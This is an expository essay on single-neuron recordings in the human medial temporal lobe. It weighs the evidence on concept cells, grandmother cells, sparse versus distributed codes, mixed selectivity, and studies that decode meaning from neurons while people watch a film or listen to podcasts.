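Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded single neurons in eight patients over 21 sessions. They first showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some chosen after an interview with the patient. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time. A few hours later, the researchers showed three to eight different pictures of each subject that had triggered a response, varying the clothing, pose and viewpoint as much as they could.

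Of the 993 units recorded, 343 were single neurons and the rest were multi-units. A unit counted as responding to a picture if its firing exceeded its average baseline by five standard deviations and included at least two spikes. By this standard, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and those units responded to an average of only 2.8% of the pictures.

The most famous of these neurons, in the hippocampus, responded to all seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston by herself. It fired about five spikes each time, within 300 milliseconds, and was nearly silent for the other 80 pictures, including those of Aniston with Brad Pitt. Another patient had a neuron that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. It also responded to Berry dressed as Catwoman, but not to other pictures of Catwoman.

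To test for invariance, the researchers scored each unit by the probability that a random picture of its preferred person or thing evoked more spikes than a random picture of anything else, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures in the same way, and called a unit invariant only if the real group scored higher than all 99. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed, with a median score of 0.94. Thirty-eight of these preferred a person, six a landmark, five an animal and two a food.

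Responses to names are harder to find. Only eight of the 132 units responded to a person or object and to its name but no other name, although the researchers didn't test names in every session. The share was higher in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026), where 86 of 314 units that responded to exactly one picture also responded to its written name. A few neurons respond across the senses. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* (2024) describes one in the amygdala that fired for a picture of a banana, the smell of banana and the word "banana".

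One multi-unit in the 2005 study responded to pictures of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House, so the unit was selective for what the patient thought the picture showed. Its response to the temple was an error, like a frog's fly detector responding to a black dot. In later experiments that showed pictures very briefly, concept cells fired when the patient recognised a picture and stayed silent when the patient failed to recognise the same picture.

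### Why one neuron per person is unlikely

A neuron that responds to one person or place might be called a "grandmother cell". The term comes from a story that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students in 1969. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) retells the story, in which a fictional neurosurgeon removes the brain cells that encode a patient's mother and then moves on to grandmothers. Strictly defined, a grandmother cell responds to one concept and nothing else.

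Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected this reading of their data for three reasons. First, eight of the 51 invariant units responded to more than one person or object, though this is fairly weak evidence because six of the eight were multi-units. Second, the researchers had tested only a tiny part of what each patient could recognise. Third, they had found an effective picture for so many neurons within half an hour, which would be surprising if each neuron had only one.

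We can quantify the third reason. Suppose a patient recognises 10,000 things and each neuron responds to just one of them. In a typical session with 42 units and 88 pictures, we would expect 42 × 88 / 10,000, or about 0.4 units, to respond. In the recordings analysed in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006), an average of 7.9 units responded per session.

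Waydo and colleagues used such data to estimate $a$, the share of all stimuli that a neuron responds to. They treated each neuron as either responding or not, and started by assuming that every value of $a$ was equally likely. If a neuron responds to $s$ out of $S$ pictures, Bayes' rule gives the probability density

$$f(a\mid s)=(S+1)\binom{S}{s}a^{s}(1-a)^{S-s}$$

They extended this to all the units in a session, including the many that never responded, and averaged the results over 34 sessions with 1,425 units. The resulting distribution had a mean of 0.54% and a peak at 0.23%. With a looser definition of a response, the mean rose to 1.2%.

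The medial temporal lobes contain roughly a billion neurons, so if 0.54% of them respond to a typical stimulus, that is about five million. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each neuron responds to between 50 and 150 of them. The code is still very sparse, but far from having one neuron for each person.

The estimate assumes that all the neurons are equally selective, and the data don't fit that assumption very well. It predicts that 15.9 units should respond in a typical session, twice as many as did. Some neurons probably respond to many more things than others, and some may have a different function. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive units, the mean rose to 0.9%.

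Other biases make the estimate too high. An electrode in the hippocampus may have 120 to 140 neurons within range, but researchers usually identify one to five, and the neurons they miss are presumably the quietest. Patients also saw things they knew well, which are more likely to trigger a response. In their 2014 review, Rey and colleagues therefore treat 50 to 150 as an upper bound.

The figure also depends on what the neurons are for. If they track only what is familiar or recent, as Waydo and colleagues consider possible, they might cover hundreds of things instead of tens of thousands. Neurons that each responded to one concept would produce the observed 7.9 responsive units per session if all the pictures came from a set of about 470 things. The argument against grandmother cells is therefore strong only if concept cells cover most of what a person knows.

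### What a hundred pictures can rule out

Suppose a neuron responds to one picture out of 100, each showing a different thing. The neuron may still respond to other concepts, because the other 99 pictures are a very small sample of what the patient knows. If the patient knows 20,000 things and the researchers choose the pictures at random, we can calculate how often a neuron that responds to several concepts would respond to none of the other 99 pictures.

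| Concepts that drive the neuron | Chance that the other 99 pictures all miss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 200 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% |

A neuron that responds to 100 concepts, near the middle of the Waydo estimate, would have a 61% chance of appearing to respond to only one. The experiment can rule out a neuron that responds to 1,000 concepts, but it can hardly distinguish one that responds to 10 from one that responds to a single concept.

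Showing more pictures would help only slowly. If a neuron responds to 10 concepts, researchers would need to show about 5,700 pictures to have a 95% chance of finding that it responds to more than one. At the usual rate of about 100 pictures in half an hour, that would take 28 hours. For a neuron that responds to two concepts, they would need 19,000 pictures.

Choosing better pictures would help more. If the concepts a neuron responds to tend to be similar or related, pictures of Jennifer Aniston's colleagues are a much harder test of whether a neuron responds only to her than pictures of landmarks and spiders. One neuron did respond to both Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*.

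A neuron that never responds in an experiment may be a concept cell whose concept was missing from the pictures, so we can't infer the number of concept cells from the share of neurons that respond.

### Does the response depend on context?

In rats and monkeys, neurons in the hippocampus often change their responses when the surroundings or the task change. If human concept cells did the same, a neuron might respond to an actor in one story and ignore the same actor in another, so the actor would be only part of what the neuron signalled.

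Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested this with nine patients. In each session they chose two people, or sometimes two places, at least one of which had triggered a response in a neuron, and wrote two short stories about each. In one story, the narrator visits the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas and meets Jackie Chan, who compliments the narrator's shirt. Patients saw and heard all four stories, then retold each from memory when they saw its opening picture. They repeated this 10 to 15 times.

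Of 737 units, 33 responded more to one person or place than to the other while patients learned the stories. Thirty-two of the 33 (97%) showed no significant difference between the two stories. When patients retold the stories, the researchers could analyse 22 of the 33 units. Sixteen of those still distinguished the person or place, and none distinguished the story. Patients did not see the person's picture during the retelling, so identical pictures cannot explain the similar responses.

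None of the other 704 units distinguished the stories during learning either. About seven should have passed by chance at the threshold the researchers used, so the test may have been too strict for neurons that fire so little. But a decoder that used every unit in a session also failed to distinguish the stories. It identified the person or place correctly 84% of the time and the story only 46% of the time, when guessing would give 50% for each.

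In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of context and many more trials. Their 16 patients saw a question, such as "Bigger?", "Like better?" or "Last seen in real life?", followed by two pictures, and chose the picture that best answered it. Each session had 300 trials using four pictures and five questions, so each question came up 60 times.

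The researchers tested whether each of 3,109 neurons changed its firing with the picture, with the question, or only for a particular combination of the two.

| What affected the neuron's firing | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | 597 | Fires for a biscuit, whatever the question |
| Question | 200 | Fires for every picture after "Older?" |
| Both picture and question (included in the rows above) | 73 | Fires for a hamburger, and more strongly after "Last seen in real life?" |
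| A specific combination (some also counted above) | 50 | Fires for a train, but only after "Brighter?" |

Most neurons that signalled a picture therefore did not signal the question, and vice versa. Even so, the two properties occurred together more often than expected by chance. 73 neurons had both, compared with about 38 if the properties were independent. In the hippocampus, 21% of picture neurons also responded to the question, compared with 7% of other neurons.

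Separate neurons can still jointly record which picture went with which question. Bausch and colleagues found that when picture neurons in the entorhinal cortex fired, this predicted the firing of question neurons in the hippocampus about 40 milliseconds later. The link appeared during and after the experiment but not before it, as if the brain had learned the pairing. However, only six sessions from four patients had suitable pairs of neurons, and the link was individually significant in only three of those sessions.

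Referees raised two objections in the article's published *Peer Review File*. The first is that a question also directs attention. A patient who has just read "Bigger?" will attend to size, so a neuron that seems to signal the question might instead signal the feature the patient is attending to. Bausch and colleagues reply that the neurons already distinguished the questions before any picture appeared. The second objection is that the researchers chose pictures that had triggered responses in an earlier session, which may have favoured neurons that ignore context. Because the researchers did not choose the questions this way, the numbers of picture and question neurons are not comparable.

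In both studies, most concept cells responded regardless of context, but the studies differ on how rare the exceptions are. If 1.6% of neurons signal specific combinations, as in the second study, the first should have included about 12 of them. It had far fewer trials for each context, so it could easily have missed them. Patients in both studies looked at isolated pictures, which are much simpler than natural speech or films.

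Even a neuron that ignores context can respond to a picture of something unrelated to its concept. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2021), which used an earlier version of the question task, describes a neuron that responded to a tie. When the patient had to compare a tie with a strawberry, the neuron also fired when the strawberry appeared. It did not fire at the strawberry when the patient saw the same two pictures but only had to count red crosses. Of 61 concept cells, 33 behaved like this, and the extra response started about 400 milliseconds later than the normal one. The simplest explanation is that the strawberry made the patient think of the tie again. Someone who knew only which pictures were on the screen would conclude that the neuron represented two unrelated things.

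### One person's associations

When a concept cell responds to several things, they are usually related. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes a neuron that responded to airplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, an actor in the film *Airplane!*. The film connects the two, although no ordinary category contains both.

In *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* (2016), De Falco and colleagues tested whether such cases were typical. Patients rated how strongly they associated the things in the pictures with each other, and the researchers compared these ratings with a web-based measure of association. Pairs that activated the same neuron had higher association scores than other pairs. The neurons' responses also matched the patients' own ratings more closely than the web scores, so personal experience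 seems to matter as well as common knowledge.

These associations can form quickly. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe an experiment in which patients learned to pair unrelated things. Some neurons that had responded to one member of a pair then began responding to the other. Concept cells also respond to the researchers who run the experiments, whom the patients first met in hospital. Relatives and these researchers are most likely to trigger a response, followed by celebrities and then strangers.

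Some researchers have recently proposed a visual explanation instead, in which a neuron responds to several faces because they look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the researchers showed each picture only once and used a weak criterion for a response, and that the responses took longer than visual processing should. A better argument is that some neurons also respond to the person's written name, which looks nothing like a face. But in the sleep study, fewer than a third of the selective units did, and visual similarity could still explain some of the rest.

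Associations are also easy to find after the fact. Arruda and Quian Quiroga show a neuron that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three acted in *Rocky* films. They take this as a sign of personal association rather than a category, since the category of *Rocky* characters would include Stallone. But Mr. T and Lundgren both played Rocky's opponents, a category that excludes Stallone. Many labels fit only two positive cases, so a picture of Apollo Creed, Rocky's opponent in the first two films, would have been a useful test.

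The identity of the person in a photograph is a real variable, and a neuron that tracks it across poses, costumes and written names does well on selectivity and invariance. Researchers can also measure personal associations independently of the neuron, by asking the patient. A neuron shaped by one patient's history, such as the airplane neuron, can therefore match a real variable too, but that variable describes the patient's memory and not a class of things in the world.

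The difference matters most for whether a unit reappears in another brain. Concept cells turn up in patient after patient, but a patient who has never seen *Airplane!* should not have a neuron that links Nielsen to airplanes because of the film. We can expect another brain to have the same kind of unit, but not one that responds to the same set of concepts. Even within one brain, that set can change during an experiment.

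### Localist or distributed?

Researchers still disagree about whether concept cells are grandmother cells. Each unit in a localist code stands for one thing. We can interpret its activity without looking at any other unit, whereas to interpret a distributed code we need the pattern across several units. A sparse code can be localist or distributed.

The information scientist Asim Roy defends the localist view. In a commentary on Barwich's article, also titled *The Value of Failure in Science*, Roy (2020) argues that concept cells have every defining property of grandmother cells, including selectivity, abstraction and responses across several senses. Roy adds that a single neuron in a population code has no meaning by definition, so a concept cell, whose activity does have a meaning, cannot be part of such a code.

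Barwich considers the grandmother cell a failed idea because it was never clearly defined, not because anyone disproved it. It was unclear whether such a cell should respond only to sight or also to smell and sound, and whether it should stand for one's own grandmother or for grandmothers in general. Barwich prefers to explain the same recordings by sparse coding, in which small groups of neurons represent a thing together.

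The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who argued for grandmother cells in 2009, has a more flexible version of the localist view. He allows many neurons to stand for the same person, so the Waydo estimate of five million neurons per stimulus does not count against his view. He also allows a neuron to respond weakly to things related to its concept without standing for them. Roy's *An extension of the localist representation theory* (2013) includes an example that fits this well, a neuron that fired for three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and less strongly for Whoopi Goldberg.

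Bowers's version is harder to refute than the strict one, but the timing of responses provides some evidence about it. If a neuron stands only for its first concept, and responds to a second because that brings the first to mind, its response to the second should come later. The tie neuron's response to the strawberry did come later. But when patients learned new pairs, the new response was as fast as the original in about half of the cases, which suggests that those neurons had come to stand for a second concept.

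Roy's argument from definition is weaker, because a neuron's activity can be meaningful without being enough to identify anything. Suppose a neuron responds to 100 of the 20,000 things a person knows. Its firing rules out 99.5% of the possibilities but leaves 100. If a second neuron with an unrelated set of 100 also fires, on average only about 0.5 of the 99 wrong candidates would remain. Two or three such neurons would usually be enough to identify the right one. It would take more neurons if their sets overlapped, as they probably do when neurons respond to associated things. Two neurons that both respond to several actors from *Friends* would narrow the choice to the cast but not show which actor is in the picture.

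## Mixed selectivity and population codes

When a concept cell responds to several things, we can usually name what connects them. Many neurons elsewhere in the brain respond to things with no obvious connection. In the prefrontal cortex, which monkeys and people use for planning and short-term memory, a neuron might fire for one picture during one task and for a different picture during another. This mixed selectivity makes the neurons hard to label one at a time, but it can make the population as a whole more useful.

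### The exclusive-or problem

Suppose a monkey sees picture A or picture B while a light shows green or red. Under a green light, it should look left for A and right for B. Under a red light, the rule reverses. Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or, because the monkey should look right if the picture is B or the light is red, but not both.

A simple readout, such as a single downstream neuron, multiplies each unit's activity by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose the monkey looks right when the total is above the threshold.

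| Picture | Light | Picture unit | Light unit | Combination unit | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Green | 0 | 0 | 0 | Left |
| B | Green | 1 | 0 | 0 | Right |
| A | Red | 0 | 1 | 0 | Right |
| B | Red | 1 | 1 | 1 | Left |

With only the picture unit and the light unit, no choice of weights works. The middle two rows require each weight to be above the threshold, and the top row requires the threshold to be at least zero. The sum of the two weights is then also above the threshold, so the monkey looks right in the bottom row, where it should look left.

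The combination unit, which fires only for B under a red light, solves the problem. If the picture and light units have weights of 1 and the combination unit has a weight of −2, the total is 1 in the middle rows and 0 in the others, so any threshold between 0 and 1 works.

The combination unit has to be nonlinear. If it fired in proportion to the sum of the other two, it would add nothing, because the readout can already compute that sum. The mixing that saves energy in linear networks therefore doesn't provide this benefit.

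Mixing can also make a unit sparser. The combination unit is active in one of four situations, while the picture unit is active in two. The combination unit arguably matches a real variable, "B under a red light", but 20 yes-or-no variables have over a million such combinations, and few of them would count as concepts.

### Mixed neurons in the prefrontal cortex

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, looked for this benefit in recordings from monkeys that had to remember two pictures, shown one after the other, from a set of four. The monkeys then either judged whether a test sequence was the same or picked out the two pictures in the right order. Four possible first pictures, three possible second pictures and two kinds of test made 24 situations.

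There are about 16.8 million ways to assign one of two responses to each of 24 situations. If every neuron responded to only one variable, or to a weighted sum of several, a simple readout could learn at most about 780,000 of these assignments, or less than 5%. This limit follows from a counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. The readout could learn all 16.8 million if enough neurons responded to different nonlinear mixtures of the variables.

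Rigotti and colleagues found that the monkeys' neurons mixed the task variables in many nonlinear ways. This gave the population's activity more independent dimensions, so a simple readout could produce more possible responses from it. The researchers could decode each aspect of the task from the population even after removing individual neurons' selectivity for it. On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, the number of dimensions collapsed. That links the mixing to performance, although a lapse of attention could have caused both the collapse and the mistakes.

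The drawback is that if every situation has its own independent pattern, learning the right response in one situation does not help a readout with the next. Monkeys seem to use both kinds of code. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024), monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same. Some prefrontal neurons responded only to the number, its order or the decision, while others responded to combinations of these. The population first represented the numbers in detail, then the decision in a form that did not depend on the numbers and generalised to new pairs.

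The amount of nonlinear mixing also varies. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* (2022) reports only limited amounts in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, with more in the prefrontal. So mixed selectivity is real and useful in some populations, but that doesn't mean every neuron in them is uninterpretable.

### Hippocampal neurons during podcasts

The most direct challenge to concept cells comes from the hippocampus. *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) describes recordings of 498 neurons in 15 epilepsy patients as they listened to six stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, totaling 7,346 words and 47 minutes.

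Few words recur often enough in 47 minutes to measure a neuron's response to each one directly, so the researchers described each noun by its embedding, a list of numbers assigned by the language model GPT-2. Words with similar uses have similar embeddings. The researchers reduced each embedding to 100 numbers and fitted a weighted sum of these to each neuron's firing. The fitted weights describe the neuron's tuning and predict its response to untested words, so they also calculated predictions for 50,000 nouns.

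The researchers could reconstruct many words exactly from the population's activity, and words with similar embeddings evoked similar patterns. This correspondence between embeddings and activity grew stronger as they included more neurons.

Single neurons looked much less orderly. The researchers took the nouns each neuron responded to most and measured how far apart their embeddings were. These nouns tended to be more scattered in meaning than randomly chosen ones, whether the list contained 10 nouns or 100. The researchers also sorted the population's activity into 13 components. The top words were significantly close in meaning for only one component, no different in spread from random words for eight, and more scattered for four.

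Yan and Hayden also report a mean lifetime sparseness of 0.369, with a standard deviation of 0.305. Lifetime sparseness measures how selectively one unit responds across inputs. It is near 0 if a neuron responds equally to every word and 1 if it responds to just one. The usual formula with this range is

$$S=\frac{1-\langle r\rangle^2/\langle r^2\rangle}{1-1/n}$$

where $r$ is the response to each of $n$ words and the angle brackets mean an average. A neuron that fires equally for 63% of words and is silent for the rest scores about 0.37. One that responds to 0.54% of them, the average in the Waydo estimate for concept cells, scores about 0.99.

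But background firing also lowers the score. Suppose a neuron fires one spike for each of 990 words and ten spikes for each of the other 10. Most people would call it highly selective, yet it scores only 0.40. Entropy, the researchers' second measure, has the same weakness. It is 1 when a neuron spreads its spikes evenly over all words, and the recorded neurons averaged 0.91. The example neuron scores 0.98, so it looks even less selective than the recorded ones. So we can't tell from these averages whether a neuron responds strongly to a few words on top of steady background firing. The large standard deviation also means that some neurons were much more selective than others.

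### The comparison with simulated concept cells

For comparison, the researchers ran the same analyses on simulated populations of concept cells, each of which responded to between 0.2% and 1% of stimuli. The simulated cells responded much more sparsely than the recorded neurons and carried less information per word. Their activity patterns had almost no relation to the distances between embeddings, however many cells the simulation included.

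Some of these differences follow from the definition of the simulated cells. A cell that is either on or off and responds to 0.54% of words can carry at most 0.05 bits per word, because it is nearly always silent, while one that responds to half of the words can carry up to 1 bit. The recorded neurons would probably carry more information per word than the simulated cells whether or not the words they responded to most strongly were related.

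The lack of semantic structure depends on how the simulation assigns concepts to cells. If it assigns them at random, "cat" and "dog" share no more cells than "cat" and "galaxy". Real concept cells often respond to related things, so a population of them would respond more similarly to related things than to unrelated ones, and this pattern would become clearer as researchers added more cells. The simulation is therefore good evidence against a population made only of very selective cells with unrelated concepts, but a weaker test of concept cells as earlier studies describe them.

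### Testing the method

The researchers inferred each neuron's tuning from a weighted sum, so its predicted response rises steadily in one direction of the embedding space and cannot have separate peaks. Words far along that direction can differ in all the other dimensions. For example, a neuron that responded to small size would respond strongly to "ant", "coin" and "whisper", which share that property but look unrelated by overall distance.

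A discussion of the post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives a more extreme example. Suppose a unit tracks entropy, physicists' measure of disorder. It becomes more active when a system is warmer and when two gases mix. Someone who lacked the concept of entropy would call the unit polysemantic.

Yan and Hayden report that each neuron's favourite words form several separate clusters, spread evenly through the space of meanings. But they found these clusters on a flat map made with t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and is designed to keep close neighbours together. Such a map can split words at the far end of one direction into several clusters. Yan and Hayden measured the spacing between clusters in the original space, but they had already used the map to assign words to clusters. To check that their fitting method didn't favour broad tuning, they repeated the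 analysis with a method that sets most weights to zero, and got the same results. This method still fits a weighted sum, so it doesn't settle whether the neurons have several separate preferences.

Random nouns are also a weak comparison for the scatter. A model fitted to firing unrelated to the story would still select words at the far end of some direction in the embedding space, and these may be more scattered than ordinary nouns. A stricter test would be to shift each neuron's spikes in time relative to the story, refit the model and measure the scatter again. If the favourite words were as scattered as before the shift, the scatter would come from the embeddings or the method.

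Sound is another possible confound. Puffay, Franch and colleagues (2026) studied hippocampal responses to both the sound and the linguistic content of speech in *Single neuron encoding of acoustic and linguistic information in the human hippocampus*. If a neuron responds to loud or long words, and these have somewhat different embeddings from other words, part of that response will look like a response to meaning in a model given only embeddings.

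The evidence that hippocampal populations carry information about word meaning is therefore much stronger than the evidence that each neuron has several unrelated preferences. Yan and Hayden take a further step in thinking that the brain uses superposition because it has more things to represent than dimensions. The medial temporal lobes have far more neurons than there are familiar people and objects, so a shortage of neurons is not obvious there. A shortage is easier to believe for combinations of things and contexts, because the number of possible combinations is practically unlimited.

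### Tuning that changes between stories

Yan and Hayden also compared each neuron's fitted tuning across stories. Tuning differed more between two stories than between two random halves of the same story, and this effect was significant in all 15 patients. Slow changes in the recording don't seem to explain it, because tuning didn't differ more between stories that were further apart in time.

The population's arrangement of words was more stable. For nouns that occurred in two stories, the researchers measured the distances between the population's responses to them in each story. The two sets of distances had an average correlation of 0.206, compared with almost exactly zero for mismatched words. One set therefore predicts only about 4% of the variation in the other. Noise must account for some of the difference, since most nouns occur only a few times per story. The arrangement is partly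 preserved, but we can't tell from this correlation how much of it would be preserved with perfect measurements.

Tuning could also appear to change without any neuron changing what it responds to. For a concept cell that responds to lighthouses, the model would show a preference for lighthouses, ships and the sea in a story about a lighthouse, but only noise in a story that mentions none of these. Two halves of one story would give similar results even for a cell with fixed preferences, because they share a topic and usually a narrator's voice.

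Models that included the preceding words give better evidence that context has an effect. A model that let these words change how a neuron responded to a noun predicted firing better than one that only let them raise or lower the neuron's overall rate. In about a quarter of the neurons, information was detectable only with the more flexible model. Such context-dependent responses are the kind of nonlinear mixing needed to solve the exclusive-or problem.

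*Attention is all you need (in the brain)* proposes a simpler mechanism, also based on hippocampal recordings made while people listened to podcasts. A neuron's response to a word is roughly a weighted sum of the responses to that word and to the words that give it context. The weights follow estimates of how strongly a language model connects the words, so they depend on which words occur together. The words' effects therefore interact, whereas fixed weights would produce linear mixing.

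Yan and Hayden also found that the population's responses to a repeated noun differed more when the preceding contexts differed more. They take this as a sign that the hippocampus keeps similar memories apart. But they measured context by the population's own firing during the previous 1 to 20 words. If neurons' firing rates rise and fall slowly, for instance with alertness, the rates just before a word and during it will be similar whatever the words mean. The result would be more convincing if context were measured from the text.

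### Two languages with a similar arrangement

The same research group found a related pattern in bilingual people. *The tower that never fell* (Yan, 2026) describes recordings of hundreds of hippocampal neurons in four people who had learned English and Spanish by about age five. The participants listened to matched stories for about two hours in each language, read phrases aloud and held conversations.

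Usually only a few neurons in every hundred responded similarly to a word and its translation, such as "earth" and "tierra". Most were tuned substantially differently in the two languages. Yet if two words evoked similar population responses in English, their translations tended to do so in Spanish. According to Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages*, this pattern held when the researchers excluded the neurons that responded similarly to translations.

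A made-up example with two neurons shows how this is possible. The numbers are spikes per second.

| Word | English, neuron 1 | English, neuron 2 | Spanish, neuron 1 | Spanish, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat / gato | 8 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Dog / perro | 8 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Galaxy / galaxia | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

If we plot each word's two firing rates as a point, "cat" and "dog" are 2 units apart in both languages, and "cat" and "galaxy" are 6 apart. The Spanish points are the English ones rotated by a quarter turn. As a result, neuron 1 fires more for animals in English but fires at the same rate for "cat" and "galaxy" in Spanish.

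The pattern of distances between a population's responses is its population geometry. Yan explains that rotation lets the languages share this geometry without interfering with each other. But a downstream neuron doesn't receive these distances. If it detected animals by checking whether neuron 1 fired more than five times per second, it would work in English and fail in Spanish. To use the shared geometry, it would need different weights for each language, or another signal indicating which language was in use. Shared geometry is therefore good evidence that two codes organise meaning alike, but weaker evidence that the rest of the brain reads them alike.

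The finding comes from only four people and two related languages. Noisy estimates alone would make a neuron's tuning look different in English and Spanish, so the agreement between languages should be compared with the agreement between two halves of the English recordings. The study's preprint, *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations*, also reports shared geometry with different readout directions in mBERT, a multilingual language model.

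### Tuning that drifts over weeks

Neurons can change what they respond to even when neither the task nor the context changes, a process called representational drift. In 2017 Laura Driscoll and colleagues published a key study of it, *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*. They used a microscope to follow the same neurons for about a month in mice that had already learned to navigate a virtual maze.

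Within a day, the relation between a neuron's activity and the task was mostly stable. Over weeks it changed greatly, and different neurons became informative about the mouse's location and the type of trial, but the mice continued to perform well. The population's activity had similar overall statistics each day, and the information it carried stayed stable for more than a week.

If a neuron's label is correct one day and wrong a month later, the label describes a temporary assignment. The variable can still be real, since the animal continues to act on it, but the neurons that receive input from the population must adjust or rely on a part of the activity pattern that changes slowly. Nobody knows how much of this applies to concept cells, because patients have electrodes for a couple of weeks at most and it is hard to confirm that a wire is recording the same neuron from one day to the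 next. The 47-minute podcast recordings are also too short to settle the question.

### Identifying a film character from many neurons

The podcast study depends on embeddings, but we don't need a language model to ask whether a population represents a person. Gerken, Darcher and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding movie content from neuronal population activity*, showed 29 patients the 83-minute film *500 Days of Summer* while recording from 2,286 units in the medial temporal lobe. They labelled every frame by which characters appeared, whether the setting was indoors or outdoors, and whether the camera angle or scene had just changed.

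The researchers called a unit responsive if its firing increased after something appeared on screen. They then trained a network to detect each label from the whole population's activity and scored its performance, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The table compares those scores with the share of responsive units in the parahippocampal cortex, the region with the clearest single-unit responses.

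| Label | Responsive units in parahippocampal cortex | Detection score, whole population |
|---|---|---|
| The character Summer | 1.9% | 0.31 |
| Outdoor scene (decoded as indoor or outdoor) | 1.1% | 0.31 |
| New scene | 6.7% | 0.20 |
| New camera angle | 52% | 0.18 |

Summer is on screen in about half of the frames, so a score of 0.31 means the network was correct about 66% of the time. A weighted sum of spike counts worked as well for characters, so a simple readout could use the information.

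The score depends heavily on how researchers separate the training frames from the test frames. When Gerken and colleagues split them at random, the score for Summer was 0.99, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. It fell to 0.31 when they left at least 32 seconds between the two sets. Even then, the network may have detected some of the places, people and moods that tend to appear with Summer.

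When Gerken and colleagues removed all 46 units that responded to the character Summer, the network still detected her almost as well. They conclude that a population code represents characters. But across the whole medial temporal lobe, the network detected her clearly better from the 46 responsive units than from 46 unresponsive ones. Responsive units were more informative on average, and there were enough other units to compensate when the responsive ones were removed.

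In the reviews published with the article, a referee doubts that the film tested concept cells at all. Concept cells respond mostly to familiar people, but the researchers chose the film partly because its actors were not well known in Germany. Their criterion also counted any increase in firing as a response, so a unit that responded to every character would count as responsive to Summer. Units that fired less when she appeared counted as unresponsive, although a decrease is just as useful to a decoder. Gerken and colleagues accept that the actors' unfamiliarity could explain the weak responses.

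The referee adds that an older experiment with pictures found the opposite. In *Decoding Visual Inputs From Multiple Neurons in the Human Temporal Lobe* (2007), about eight units, each firing about four spikes, were enough to identify pictures far better than chance. The referee says the unresponsive units added nothing. Many of the pictures showed famous people.

The film result also depends on pooling, because Gerken and colleagues combined units from 29 brains as if they belonged to one. No single patient's units matched the pooled score for Summer, and only four patients' units scored above 0.2. Darcher, Gerken and colleagues (2026) have released the recordings in *Human neuron activity during an 83-minute movie*, so others can test which units are selective for one character.

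### More specialised neurons for language

Recordings from outside the medial temporal lobe show that neural responses during running speech aren't always a confusing mixture. In *Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models*, Cai, Kfir and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in the frontal and temporal cortex while people produced sentences. They recorded 579 neurons in eight patients holding natural conversations, according to Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Find Individual Neurons That Capture the Building Blocks of Human Speech*.

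NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026) describes a division of labour among neurons. Some represented a word's part of speech or its grammatical relation to other words, while others tracked the structure of the whole sentence and the transitions between phrases. It also reports that activity just before people spoke predicted properties of what they were about to say.

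These neurons are specialised, but not monosemantic as a concept cell might be. A neuron that signals nouns fires for thousands of words with unrelated meanings, so its responses would look scattered if we measured only the distances between those words. The neuron still matches a real variable, part of speech. Cai and colleagues also found that the neurons' activity depended on the particular sentence, so specialisation and mixing occurred together. Like the podcast study, theirs relied on language models to find the variables. A neuron that appears to signal grammar might instead respond to something correlated with it, such as the rhythm of speech.

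### Pictures and running speech

Yan and Hayden don't think their results disprove concept cells. They suggest that isolated pictures favor dedicated neurons in the hippocampus, while speech, with thousands of words passing quickly, favors using each neuron for many meanings. Concept cells would then be one end of a continuum.

Differences in method could produce much of the same contrast. The stories contained one word every 0.38 seconds on average, while a concept cell typically starts to respond about 0.3 seconds after a picture appears. If its timing is similar for speech, much of its response to "lighthouse" will occur during the next word or two. An analysis that doesn't allow for this delay will make the cell appear to respond to whatever words came next. The cell may also fire when the patient merely thinks of a lighthouse, as the neuron for ties did when a patient was comparing a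 tie with a strawberry.

A concept cell would also be hard to identify with the podcast method. The Jennifer Aniston neuron fired about five spikes per picture. If a story mentioned the neuron's concept twice, the recording would contain about ten relevant spikes, far too few to fit 100 weights. Picture experiments avoid this problem by repeating pictures that have already triggered a response, but they reveal little about what the other neurons do.

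Neither approach samples the quietest neurons well. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (Magyar and Collins, 2014) argues from picture recordings that the vast majority of neurons in the medial temporal lobe are almost silent. If so, a small group of more active neurons could dominate what researchers measure during speech, while many very selective cells stay silent because nobody mentions their concepts. Broad and selective neurons would then be mostly different cells, whereas on Yan and Hayden's account the same cell could be selective for pictures and broad for speech.

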